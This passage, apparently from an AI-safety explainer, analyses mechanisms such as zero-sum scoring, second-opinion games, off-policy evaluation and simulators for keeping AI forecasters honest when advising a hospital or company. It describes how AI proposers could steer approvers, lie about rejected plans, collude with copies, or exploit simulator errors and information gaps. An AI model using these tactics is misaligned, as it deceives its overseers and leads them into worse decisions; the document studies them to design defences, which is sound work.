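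In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit is deciding whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% risk of dying without it and a 20% risk with it. A lone forecaster scores best by claiming that the extra care would slightly raise the risk, because the unit then withholds it, and outcomes are easier to predict at 90% risk than at 20%. If an honest rival says 20%, the unit gives the extra care anyway, and a forecaster who claimed a 91% risk loses about 1.0 under the quadratic score.

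### Why lying doesn't pay

Switching from plan A to plan B raises an honest forecaster's expected score from 0.5 to 0.625. But it raises its rival's score by the same amount, so the difference between their scores stays at zero. A proposer can therefore gain only by forecasting the adopted plan more accurately than its rivals.

This removes the motive for steering, but Hudson also has to show that proposers can't settle into lies that mislead the hospital. In the proof, Hudson assumes that all proposers know the true probabilities and looks for equilibria, meaning sets of reports in which no proposer can gain by changing only its own.

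An honest proposer never expects a negative payment, because no rival can expect a higher score on the adopted plan than an honest report earns. Every proposer can therefore expect at least zero by reporting honestly. Since the payments add up to zero, every proposer expects exactly zero in any equilibrium, and none can expect more by changing its report.

If both proposers claim 0.6 for plan B, the hospital adopts it. Either one could lower its own forecast to the true 0.25. The hospital would still adopt B because of the other's 0.6, and the honest proposer would expect to gain 0.245. Now suppose both understate A at 0.2, so that B again looks better. Either one could report the true 0.5, which would get A adopted, and would expect to gain 0.18. Because a proposer gains by correcting either lie, in every equilibrium the hospital adopts A and both proposers forecast A honestly.

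Optimistic choice matters most when a proposer overstates a plan. Another proposer can correct the overstatement without changing the choice, unlike a trader in a decision market, so the hospital still scores the correction. But the hospital carries out the bad plan whenever a proposer lies this way. It loses 25 on average while the liar loses 0.245, so the method protects the hospital only if the proposers respond to the penalty.

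Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this whatever the approver's preferences are. In the 2024 preprint, Hudson stated the result without that condition. Either version implies that a designer shouldn't expect another accuracy reward to produce this kind of honesty by accident.

An approver could get much the same information from the earlier arrangement, in which one expert is rewarded with an outcome share and another is scored for accuracy. That arrangement doesn't require the two experts to know the same things. With zero-sum scoring, nobody has to put a number on the value of a result, and the approver can rank the plans however it likes. But the approver has to compare whole forecasts, which can be harder than judging the one result that occurs.

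Zero-sum scoring also gives proposers no reason to invent a better plan. A proposer that submits a plan with a 0.7 chance of success still expects zero if its rival can forecast that plan equally well. The hospital would have to pay for planning separately, and paying the planner a share of the outcome would again give it a stake in the decision. Having some AI systems write the plans and others forecast them is cleaner. The forecasters would also need a flat fee, since their scores average zero.

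### What the hospital learns about rejected plans

In the last row of the table, a proposer that reports 0.1 for B instead of 0.25 loses nothing, because the hospital adopts A and never tests the forecast for B. Honest reporting about every plan is always an equilibrium, but some sets of reports with false forecasts for rejected plans are also equilibria.

Hudson points out that these forecasts can't be too far off, because a rival could gain by getting the misjudged plan adopted. Suppose B's true chance is 0.4 and one proposer reports 0.1. Its rival could report just over 0.5 so that the hospital adopts B. This exaggeration would lower the rival's expected score by about 0.02, but the first proposer's error would lower its own by 0.18, leaving the rival about 0.16 ahead.

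Under the quadratic score, the forecast for a rejected plan can differ from its true chance of success by at most the gap between that chance and the best plan's. When B's true chance is 0.4, its forecast must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. When the true chance is 0.25, as in the original example, the forecast can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which is almost no constraint. The check therefore works well only when the rejected plan is nearly as good as the best one. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme forecasts more heavily and would rule out forecasts for B below about 0.08.

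### Other ways to choose

An approver that receives conflicting forecasts may not want to ignore the less favorable one. Hudson shows that it can average the forecasts instead if there are only two proposers and the approver maximizes expected value or has similarly consistent preferences.

With more proposers, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. Suppose six proposers all report 0 for A and 0.25 for B. If one switched to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages would be about 0.17 and 0.21, and the hospital would still adopt B. Two switching together could get A adopted and profit from it. The hospital can also fix this by picking one proposer at random and following its forecasts, which gives every proposer some chance of correcting the rest.

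A disagreement-seeking approver adopts a plan on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise adopts the best plan. If a proposer lied about B, the approver would adopt B and the proposer would lose money, so honesty about every plan becomes strictly best. But this relies on the proposers having perfect knowledge. If two honest proposers gave B chances of 0.25 and 0.26 and agreed on everything else, the hospital would adopt B because of that 0.01 difference.

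A small lottery is more practical. Unlike Chen and colleagues' weighted lottery, one with zero-sum scoring and optimistic choice lets the hospital leave out plans it would never be willing to carry out and avoid dividing scores by small probabilities. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions, proposers forecast every plan in the lottery honestly, and each plan is as likely to be chosen as it would be if the hospital knew the truth.

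In the earlier example, a lone proposer gained by claiming 0.2 for a plan with a true chance of 0.1, which kept the hospital from removing the plan. Against an honest rival, the same claim still keeps the plan in the lottery, but the proposer loses 0.02 whenever the plan is drawn.

The method can also handle long lists of plans. The hospital can split the list in half, ask what would happen if it chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat. A thousand plans take about ten comparisons. If a separate forecaster predicts which plan will win, the hospital can compare that plan with all the others together and finish in one comparison. It also helps to split broad plans into specific ones, because a vague plan leaves later choices that a forecast can still influence.

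### The toy experiments

Hudson returned to the toy environment described earlier, where a randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities. He compared two zero-sum versions of training with ordinary training, which had taught models to steer the approver. In one version, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Both versions became more accurate across all eight actions, and the approver's gains kept rising after they had levelled off for the ordinary model.

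A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. The dropout version removed the distortion faster and more fully than training the model as though its forecasts had no influence on the choice. The frozen-copy version did about as well as that simpler fix. Averaging the forecasts, switching to the Brier score, adding more forecasters and pretraining on historical data made no major difference.

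These results confirm the algebra more than they test how a capable AI system would behave. As Hudson notes, the frozen-copy version gives nearly the same training updates as removing the forecasts' influence on the decision. A designer who controls the training calculation could remove that influence directly. The harder case is a model that plans ahead and works out for itself how its forecasts affect the decision, which these small models couldn't do.

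### When proposers know different things

Hudson's main proof fails if one proposer knows more about a plan than its rival does. Suppose plan A's true chance of success is 0.5 and plan B's is 0.45. Both proposers know A's chance, but only the first knows B's. The second's best guess for B is 0.2. If the first is honest, the hospital adopts A and both expect a reward of zero. If the first claims 0.51 for B, the hospital adopts B. The exaggeration lowers the first proposer's expected score by about 0.007, but ignorance lowers the rival's by 0.125, so the first expects to come out about 0.118 ahead. The hospital ends up with a plan that is 5 percentage points less likely to succeed.

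In general, a proposer can gain by overstating a plan when its rival's error about that plan is larger than the exaggeration needed to get it adopted. So the old preference for predictable plans becomes a preference for plans that the rival understands poorly.

A careful rival might anticipate this, estimate B's chance of success given that the other proposer has pushed for it, and raise its forecast accordingly. But that forecast would no longer reflect only the rival's own evidence about B, so the hospital might find it hard to interpret.

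Honest mistakes also cause problems. If the less informed proposer sincerely gives B a 0.55 chance when the truth is 0.25, optimistic choice adopts B. The better-informed proposer can't prevent this by reporting 0.25, and it has no incentive to, because it expects to gain 0.18 if B is adopted. Adding proposers makes this worse because the hospital acts on the most optimistic forecast.

Averaging the reports reduces the effect of one proposer's optimism but makes it easier for a proposer to steer the decision deliberately. In the example where B's true chance is 0.45, the informed proposer could report B honestly and claim that A has no chance. The averages would be 0.25 for A and 0.325 for B. The hospital would adopt B and never test the lie about A, and the informed proposer would receive a reward of 0.125.

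Hudson lists competitors having different information as an open theoretical problem. The dropout experiment is mildly reassuring, because the models became more accurate even though the two forecasts differed. But small random differences within one network are much less tempting to exploit than a lasting advantage, such as a vendor's AI system having access to the vendor's own test results.

### Copies and collusion

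The simplest way to give two proposers the same information is to use two copies of one model. Neither copy then has a lasting advantage, but both make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly estimates A's chance at 0.2, both copies will honestly report that estimate, and scoring them against each other won't reveal the error.

The proof assumes that each proposer treats its rival's forecast as fixed, but a proposer competing against a copy of itself might expect the copy to report whatever it reports. The difference between their scores would then be zero for any forecast, so the proposer would have no reason to be honest or dishonest. Training can avoid this by holding one copy's forecast constant while adjusting the other's, as Hudson's experiments did, but a model that reasons about its copies after training may still notice that their forecasts will match its own.

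Proposers can't make money by colluding against the hospital alone, because their payments add up to zero. They can't profit from a well-informed honest proposer either, since it never expects a negative payment. But colluding costs them nothing. If both proposers claim 0.6 for B, the hospital adopts the worse plan and each expects zero. Even a small outside benefit from B would make colluding worthwhile.

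Such an agreement is hard to sustain because either proposer could earn 0.245 by secretly breaking it and reporting honestly on B. This incentive is probably weaker for two copies of a model with the same goal than for rival companies. Adding a third, independent proposer restores the penalty. If it reports honestly while the other two claim 0.6, its expected gain is 0.245 and each colluder's expected loss is about 0.12.

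### Paying a rival to find the missing detail

A second proposer can also help when forecasts are accurate but leave out what matters, as in the earlier software example. No scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to choose the right level of detail, but Hudson and colleagues show that scoring two proposers jointly can.

In the second-opinion mechanism, the first proposer divides the possible outcomes into groups, and the second may split those groups further. Each version gets a simplicity score between 0 and 1, which falls as the number of groups rises. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores of the first and second versions, the first proposer receives 2*S*₁ − *S*₂ and the second receives the negative of that. If the extra detail changes the approver's decision, the first proposer also loses 4 to the second, which is more than the first could gain by using fewer groups.

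The software has four possible results: it exceeds its target, meets it, has a minor failure or has a major failure. Let simplicity be one minus a quarter of the number of groups. Suppose the first proposer reports only two groups, success and failure, which leads the company to choose the update. The second proposer splits failures into minor and major, and the company switches back to the old software. The first proposer receives

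2 × 0.5 − 0.25 − 4 = −3.25.

If the first proposer had reported success, minor failure and major failure from the start, no further detail would have changed the decision. The second proposer's best option would have been to repeat the same groups, and the first would have received 0.25. Hudson and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the first proposer always gives the simplest description for which no further detail would change the decision.

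Sometimes an approver wants only enough information to make the right choice. The rebuttal mechanism lets the first proposer answer the second with more detail, and penalizes the second if that answer restores the original decision. In the software example, the first proposer can then report no detail, and the company correctly keeps the old software by default. The second proposer could persuade the company to switch by separating success from failure, but the first would reverse that by separating minor failures from major ones. The second would then receive −6.25, compared with −2.25 for leaving the report alone.

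The company gets the right decision with very little reading, but it learns nothing about why the decision is right. The second-opinion mechanism is therefore better for an approver that wants to check the reasoning or use the forecast for something else.

Both mechanisms reward proposers for changing the approver's mind, so something else must make the forecasts accurate. The basic versions assume that an accurate full forecast already exists and the proposers only simplify it. Another version combines the second-opinion rewards with zero-sum scoring. When the two proposers' forecasts would lead to different decisions, it multiplies the accuracy reward so that a proposer loses more by lying than it gains by winning the argument.

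With two outcomes and the quadratic score, that multiplier equals 4 divided by the square of the difference between the forecasts. If the proposers put the adopted plan's chance of success at 0.50 and 0.52, the multiplier is 10,000, and one proposer loses about 400 to the other whether the plan succeeds or fails. The theory assumes that both proposers know the truth, so this should never happen in equilibrium. But real forecasters will often differ by two percentage points, so the hospital would need a cap, which would weaken the guarantee.

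### Tests on images and code

Hudson and colleagues first trained a network to show a judge as few pixels of a handwritten digit as possible. The same network played every turn, taking the previous selection as input and choosing a new one. Its reward was higher when it revealed fewer pixels. It also received a bonus if its additions changed the judge's answer and a penalty if the next turn's additions did.

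After 400 training steps, it revealed about 35 of the image's 784 pixels, and the judge identified 98.6% of the digits. When one selection had to serve for two images, it used about 54 pixels and the judge was equally accurate.

The selections were less robust than the theory predicts. When the researchers added up to 32 more pixels, chosen to change the judge's answer, only 41% of the single-image selections led to an answer that stayed the same and matched the one from the full image. For pairs of images the figure was 18%. Checking more replies during training and penalizing smaller changes in the judge's answer raised the single-image figure to 91%, but the network then revealed about 72 pixels. So a short summary that gives the right answer may still leave out evidence that could change it, and a weak second proposer won't find that evidence.

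The other experiments used short programming problems. Claude Opus 5 saw two solutions and wrote tests to help Claude Sonnet 5, which couldn't see the code, decide which was better. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut that to just under two, but the judge then made worse decisions. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal game led to fewer tests and more accurate judgments than the ordinary prompts. One rebuttal prompt led to 86% accuracy with an average of 2.5 tests.

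No second model actually replied in that experiment, so it shows that describing the game makes a good prompt. It doesn't show that competition keeps a model honest. The researchers also trained eight open models on the second-opinion rewards. The average number of tests fell in six of them:

| Model | Tests before training | Tests after training | Judge's accuracy before | Judge's accuracy after |
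| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight models, by almost four points on average across all eight, and by between four and nine points in the three that cut the most tests. Only Nemotron 3 Nano's fall was statistically significant, and Hudson and colleagues describe accuracy as close to flat. The judge in this experiment could also read the code, which should have made missing tests less harmful. The training clearly taught most of the models to be brief, but the evidence that they kept everything relevant is weaker.

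## Estimating rejected plans from past data and simulators

Zero-sum scoring puts almost no limit on what proposers can claim about plan B once the hospital rejects it. To test those claims without carrying out the plan, the hospital must estimate how plan B would have turned out. If other hospitals have faced similar backlogs, it can start with their records. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation because it uses records of choices made under one policy, or way of choosing, to estimate how another would have performed.

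### Three estimators

Suppose hospitals have faced 1,000 similar backlogs, and each time they adopted a plan of type B with probability 0.05. They adopted it 50 times, and it succeeded 14 times. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) compare three ways of estimating a plan's value from records like these.

The model-based estimate uses a statistical model *m*(*x*) that predicts plan B's result from the features *x* of a case. It averages the predictions over all *n* cases, including those where the hospital chose something else:

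(1/*n*) Σ *m*(*x*ᵢ).

The inverse-probability estimate uses only real results. Let *b*ᵢ be 1 if the hospital in case *i* adopted plan B and 0 otherwise, *y*ᵢ the result, and *p*ᵢ the recorded probability of adopting B. The estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *b*ᵢ*y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

The weighted lottery uses the same division. Each success counts as 1/0.05 = 20, so the estimate is 14 × 20/1,000 = 0.28. Its standard error is about 0.07, so the records fit a true chance of 0.22 about as well as one of 0.34.

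The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the real results to correct them:

(1/*n*) Σ [*m*(*x*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ))/*p*ᵢ].

If the model predicts 0.40 for every case, the 50 adoptions should have produced 20 successes, six more than they did. The correction is −6 × 20/1,000 = −0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.28.

Let Δ be the model's error in a case, and let δ be 1 minus the ratio of the true adoption probability to the recorded one. Dudík and colleagues show that the model-based estimate is biased by the average of Δ, and the inverse-probability estimate by the average of δ times the plan's true value. The doubly robust estimate is biased by the average of Δ × δ, so it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. When both are wrong, the errors multiply, and the product of two small errors is smaller still. Taking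 0.28 as the truth, the example gives:

| | Model-based | Inverse-probability | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model and probabilities right | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Model predicts 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Recorded probability is 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Both errors | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A good model also reduces noise. If plan B works 50% of the time in half of the cases and 6% of the time in the rest, a model that captures this difference cuts the standard error from 0.074 to 0.056. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimates on nine public datasets, where they knew the exact probabilities. The model-based estimate had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimate was less noisy than the inverse-probability one.

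These results assume that nobody chose the plan by looking at the records used to evaluate it, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states. An AI proposer that has read the records can submit whatever kind of plan happened to do well in them, so the hospital should hold some records back from it.

### Overlap and effective sample size

Reweighting past results works only if there is overlap, meaning that past hospitals had some chance of adopting the plan in every kind of case. If a proposer invents a kind of plan that nobody has adopted, the inverse-probability estimate is zero however good the plan is, because no past result counts towards it. The doubly robust estimate reduces to the model's prediction, a guess about plans unlike any the model was fitted to.

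Weak overlap is more common than none, and the usual measure of it is the effective sample size. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight on each case, here 20 for an adoption of plan B and 0 otherwise. The effective sample size is

(Σ*w*ᵢ)²/Σ*w*ᵢ².

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that the records contain. In the example it is 1,000²/(50 × 400) = 50, the number of adoptions. But suppose one of those 50 hospitals had only a 0.001 chance of adopting plan B. Its weight would be 1,000, and the effective sample size would fall below 4. An average weight far from 1 is another warning sign. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking that the average is close to 1, and that hospital would raise it to 1.98.

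The harder a system searches for good plans, the less past records resemble what it submits. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluated language models that write *N* answers and keep the one with the best score. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts when *N* was 1 to about 25 when *N* was 256 and about 10 when *N* was 512.

The problem is worse for long sequences of actions because the weights multiply. If a plan has ten steps and past hospitals took each one with probability one half, about one record in 1,024 follows the whole plan, and that record gets a weight of 1,024. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a treatment policy built on a language model against the records of 500 patients, and the effective sample size was 1.9. Lee et al.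 estimate the policy's value with a fitted model instead of these weights, so they don't judge that estimate by this figure.

Plans written in free text combine both problems, since each plan is new and a long one involves thousands of word choices. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to rank five language-model set-ups by reweighting one set-up's answers to 4,961 prompts. They smoothed the weights until the effective sample size rose from under 1% to over 80%, yet the estimates ordered pairs of set-ups correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The logged answers too rarely included the kind of answer the other set-ups typically gave. An estimate can therefore be unreliable even when its effective sample size is high, although a low one is still a reason to distrust it. For the hospital, reweighting is practical only after sorting plans into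 a few broad types, and it then can't show how this particular plan B differs from others of its type.

### Approvals that depended on unrecorded reasons

Suppose half of the 1,000 hospitals had an experienced surgical lead, but nobody recorded which ones. Those hospitals adopted plan B 9% of the time, and it worked 30% of the time. The others adopted it 1% of the time, and it worked 10% of the time. On average this produces the records above, with 50 adoptions and 14 successes. But plan B's average chance of working across all the hospitals is 0.20, not the 0.28 seen in the hospitals that adopted it.

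Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives bail, loans and hiring as examples. In each, the result is known only if someone approved the case, perhaps for reasons missing from the data. A better model doesn't help if it uses the same incomplete features. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes that analysts can inspect overlap but can't test whether the records contain every reason that mattered. When a judge or manager saw more than the records show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain error measures. Records from a lottery avoid the problem because the hospital set the probabilities itself.

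Confounding can also enter through the outcome measure. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained treatment policies on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. One policy showed a small but highly statistically significant gain over the doctors, and the result passed a standard check for hidden causes. But the reward was based on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill a patient was at the start. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's initial condition, the gain fell by three-quarters and was no longer significant. The adjustment is a stress test and may also have removed some real benefit.

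Rhee also found that estimating a policy's value with the model used to train it gave results 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted model. A proposer's own model is therefore unreliable for evaluating its plans, even when nobody intends to deceive.

### Showing evaluators simulated consequences

When no records resemble a plan, the hospital can simulate it. Liang and colleagues trained their better shopping assistant on simulated consequences, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A chatbot that can see each product's features advises a simulated customer who can't. The customer picks a product or buys nothing. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then generates the outcome. A simulated evaluator sees this outcome before judging which of two conversations was better. Llama 3.1 70B served as both the evaluator and the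 world model, and training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

With a Llama 2 7B chatbot trained on immediate ratings, customers' average utility was −0.71, on the scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1. Training on simulated hindsight raised this to 0.18, or to 0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes. In the study with 200 people, once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, satisfaction with the assistant trained on immediate ratings fell by about 1.1 points, to 2.65, while satisfaction with the RLHS assistant did not fall.

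Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model give the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone, because the world model never sees the conversation and so nothing the chatbot says can change the simulated outcome of a given purchase. That removes the reward for overselling a product, but the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys, so it can gain by recommending products that the world model overrates. A two-year hospital plan leaves far more room for this than shopping, where the outcome was mostly whether the product had a required feature. Liang and colleagues accept that their simple query may not capture complex processes with many stages.

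Later work simulates longer chains of events. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues) presents a proof of concept that projects how a model's advice would spread through society over time. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026) simulates plans before the choice instead of after it. An AI agent planning a day's driving submits up to four plans, and a tool runs each one to the end of the day in a copy of the simulated city. The copy contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and incidents already seen. The tool then recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day, though the agent may override it.

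### How proposers exploit a simulator's errors

A proposer can exploit a simulator without understanding it. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 plans, each with a true chance of success of 0.25, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.57, which is higher than an accurate estimate of 0.5 for plan A. Training can have the same effect because it reinforces whatever kind of plan the simulator overrates.

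*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. The main theorem covers any set of policies that a system can vary continuously, such as by making an action slightly more or less likely. On such a set, a simulator that doesn't score all policies equally is exploitable unless its ranking exactly matches the real one. Limiting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

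The size of the mistakes can be limited, though. Suppose that each step of a plan earns between 0 and 1, and that the simulator's probabilities for the next step are never off by more than δ in total. The simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the number of steps that matter is at most

*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

With a 1% error per step and a tolerance of 1, *H* is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.25% extends *H* to only 21 steps. At 100 steps, the bound gives no useful guarantee with a 1% error. The bound covers the worst case, and ordinary mistakes may be much smaller, but a proposer under strong optimization pressure tends to find cases near the worst one.

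### Checks on a simulator

The most direct check is to also simulate the plans the hospital adopts and compare the simulated results with the real ones. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a similar audit for AI-generated scores, using 50 to 200 trusted labels for each system being evaluated. In their test, the scores were reliable for three ordinary systems but overstated the quality of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a plan either succeeds or fails, 200 results are about enough to detect an average error of 0.07. A single hospital adopts too few plans to get 200 results, so it would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals.

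The audit should cover each proposer separately, because a simulator can be accurate on most proposers' plans but badly wrong on plans from a proposer that has learned the simulator's weaknesses. If the simulator helped choose which plans were adopted, those plans will include a disproportionate number that it overrated, so a few plans adopted at random make a fairer test.

The hospital can also train the simulator to close the gap between simulated and real results. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a language model when the next state it predicts is close to the one that actually follows. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value. The adversary can find policies the simulator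 misjudges before a proposer might find them, but it needs real results to measure the gap.

Using several simulators helps to the extent that their errors differ. Averaging four with independent errors would lower the best-looking plan's estimate from 0.57 to about 0.41, below plan A's. But simulators that learned from the same data will share many errors, which averaging doesn't remove. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) builds each of its simulators on a different underlying model and compares all of them with the real conversation.

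Using several simulators also shows which measurements depend on the choice of simulator. In *FIGS* (2026), each of three AI assistants had roughly the same sycophancy rate whichever model played the user, but failure rates on another measure rose steeply with stronger simulators. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found that telling a simulator the patient's diagnosis changed results by at most 1.4 percentage points, while the type of simulator mattered much more.

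*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) ran a different test, showing a trained model 441 pairs of its own plans and asking which plan in each pair the simulator would rate higher. The model couldn't reliably tell. This is limited evidence that it had not learned which plans the simulator rates highly, since training can instill a habit that the model can't describe.

Finally, the hospital can discount estimates that are likely to be wrong. It could subtract a proposer's average past overestimate, or mark down plans on which simulators disagree, much as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does when evaluators disagree. Some pessimistic methods treat entering any poorly understood situation as a bad outcome. This makes overrated plans less attractive, but it also penalizes good plans for being new. Pessimism is therefore better suited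 to deciding whether to try a plan than to scoring a forecast, where underestimates also cause problems.

### How much bias honesty can survive

Suppose that the hospital always adopts the plan with the higher forecast. It scores that forecast on the real result, and the other forecast on an estimate *z* of the rejected plan's chance of success. Squared error would bring back the pull towards predictable plans. A real result is 0 or 1, so even an honest forecast of 0.5 for plan A has a squared error of 0.25, whereas a precise estimate of 0.5 would cost it nothing. The hospital should instead mix the two possible quadratic scores:

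*z* × (score if the plan succeeds) + (1 − *z*) × (score if the plan fails).

The average of this mixture depends only on the average of *z*. If the estimate is right on average, an honest proposer expects 1.125 whichever plan the hospital adopts, the same as under the weighted lottery. The proposer then does best by being honest about both plans, and the hospital never has to carry out the worse one.

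If the estimate is too high by *b*, the proposer does best to forecast a rejected plan *b* too high as well. A larger bias can change the decision. Suppose the estimate overstates plan B by *b*. A proposer that knows this and lets the hospital adopt A can expect at most 1.125 − *b* + 2*b*². It could instead report about 0.375 for both plans, with B slightly ahead, so that the hospital adopts B and scores that forecast on B's real result. That earns about 1.06, which is better once *b* exceeds 0.073. The proposer also does better by getting B adopted if the estimate understates plan A by more than about 0.10.

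Those margins are narrow, since the unrecorded surgical leads alone caused a bias of 0.08. Random error matters too if the proposer can foresee it. With a standard error of 0.07, the estimate for plan B will be more than 0.073 too high about one time in seven, and a proposer that has read the same records can work out when this will happen. If a proposer has private knowledge that gives it good reason to think this version of plan B is better than earlier ones, it still scores best by predicting the estimate, so the hospital never learns what the proposer knows.

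The hospital can correct a known bias. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) shows how to keep forecasters honest when the scorer sees only an error-prone verdict on what happened. Let *e*₀ be the share of failing plans that a simulator wrongly passes, and *e*₁ the share of successful plans that it wrongly fails. With *v* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the hospital uses

*z* = (*v* − *e*₀)/(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

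in the mixture above. If *e*₀ is 0.2 and *e*₁ is 0.1, the simulator passes plan B 37.5% of the time. The correction turns this into (0.375 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.25, the true chance. As *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes, the method fails if the two error rates add up to 1, because the verdict then carries no information. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a trial of this kind of scoring on forecasts about scientific claims whose true status would never be settled.

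The correction works only if the error rates apply to the plan being estimated. If a proposer has learned which failing plans the simulator passes, its plans have a higher *e*₀ than its rivals' plans. If the rate for its plans is 0.4 but the hospital assumes 0.2, the corrected estimate for plan B rises from 0.25 to about 0.46, almost as high as plan A's.

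## Grading rejected plans with later evidence and independent judges

Real results are harder to exploit than a simulator, and some may arrive after the hospital has chosen. The hospital can try plan B on a small scale, another hospital may adopt it, or a panel may reconsider it a year later with hindsight. The hospital can then score the forecast for B against any of these instead of the simulator's estimate.

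### Trying out a rejected plan

Suppose the hospital adopts plan A but gives plan B a 10% chance of a pilot in one department, and multiplies the score from any pilot by 10. If pilots succeed as often as full plans do, this works like the weighted lottery, except that if the worse plan is drawn, the hospital tries it in only one department.

A pilot's results may differ from the full plan's, though. If the hospital's keenest surgeon runs the pilot, B will look better than it is. As with a biased estimate, the proposer gains by steering the hospital towards B once the pilot overstates B's chances by more than about 0.07. The hospital can avoid this by asking only for forecasts of pilot results and giving each plan the same chance of a pilot whether or not it is adopted. It then has to judge for itself how pilot results carry over to full plans. Another hospital's experience with B costs nothing,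 but that hospital probably chose B because it expected B to work there.

Pilot experiments in AI research can take very little compute. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers that test each method they propose by training a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A laboratory can run pilots this small for many of the proposals it would otherwise reject.

An organization with less money will want to pilot only the promising rejected plans, which biases the evidence. Suppose half of the rejected plans have a 0.4 chance of success and half have a 0.1 chance. The proposer can't tell them apart, so its honest forecast for each is 0.25. Managers can partly tell, and they pilot 60% of the better plans and 20% of the worse ones. Out of 1,000 rejected plans, they pilot 300 better and 100 worse ones, and 130 of those 400 succeed. Since only piloted plans are scored, the proposer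 does best by forecasting 0.325 for every plan.

Dividing each score by the plan's chance of being piloted (0.6 or 0.2) removes the bias, but managers who choose on a hunch can't say what that chance was. The hospital therefore needs to set the chances before drawing lots, and it shouldn't let a low forecast rule out a pilot.

### Research ideas before and after execution

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) provides the best evidence on how plans look before and after someone carries them out. In an earlier study, reviewers had preferred research ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ideas from human experts. In the new one, 43 researchers each named their preferred topics and received one idea at random to carry out, so that they couldn't pick the ones that looked best. Nineteen ideas came from the human experts and 24 from the AI system.

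The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, then submitted their code and a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the AI system, wrote 181 reviews.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
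| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but that difference was not statistically significant when each project counted once.

The first ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With only 24 AI projects, the true correlation for AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

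Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Those who read the finished paper could see whether it did, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea had impressed reviewers partly because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human studies this way in six of the AI ideas and none of the human-written ones. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions, but they show how a proposer can gain approval by promising work that someone else would have to do.

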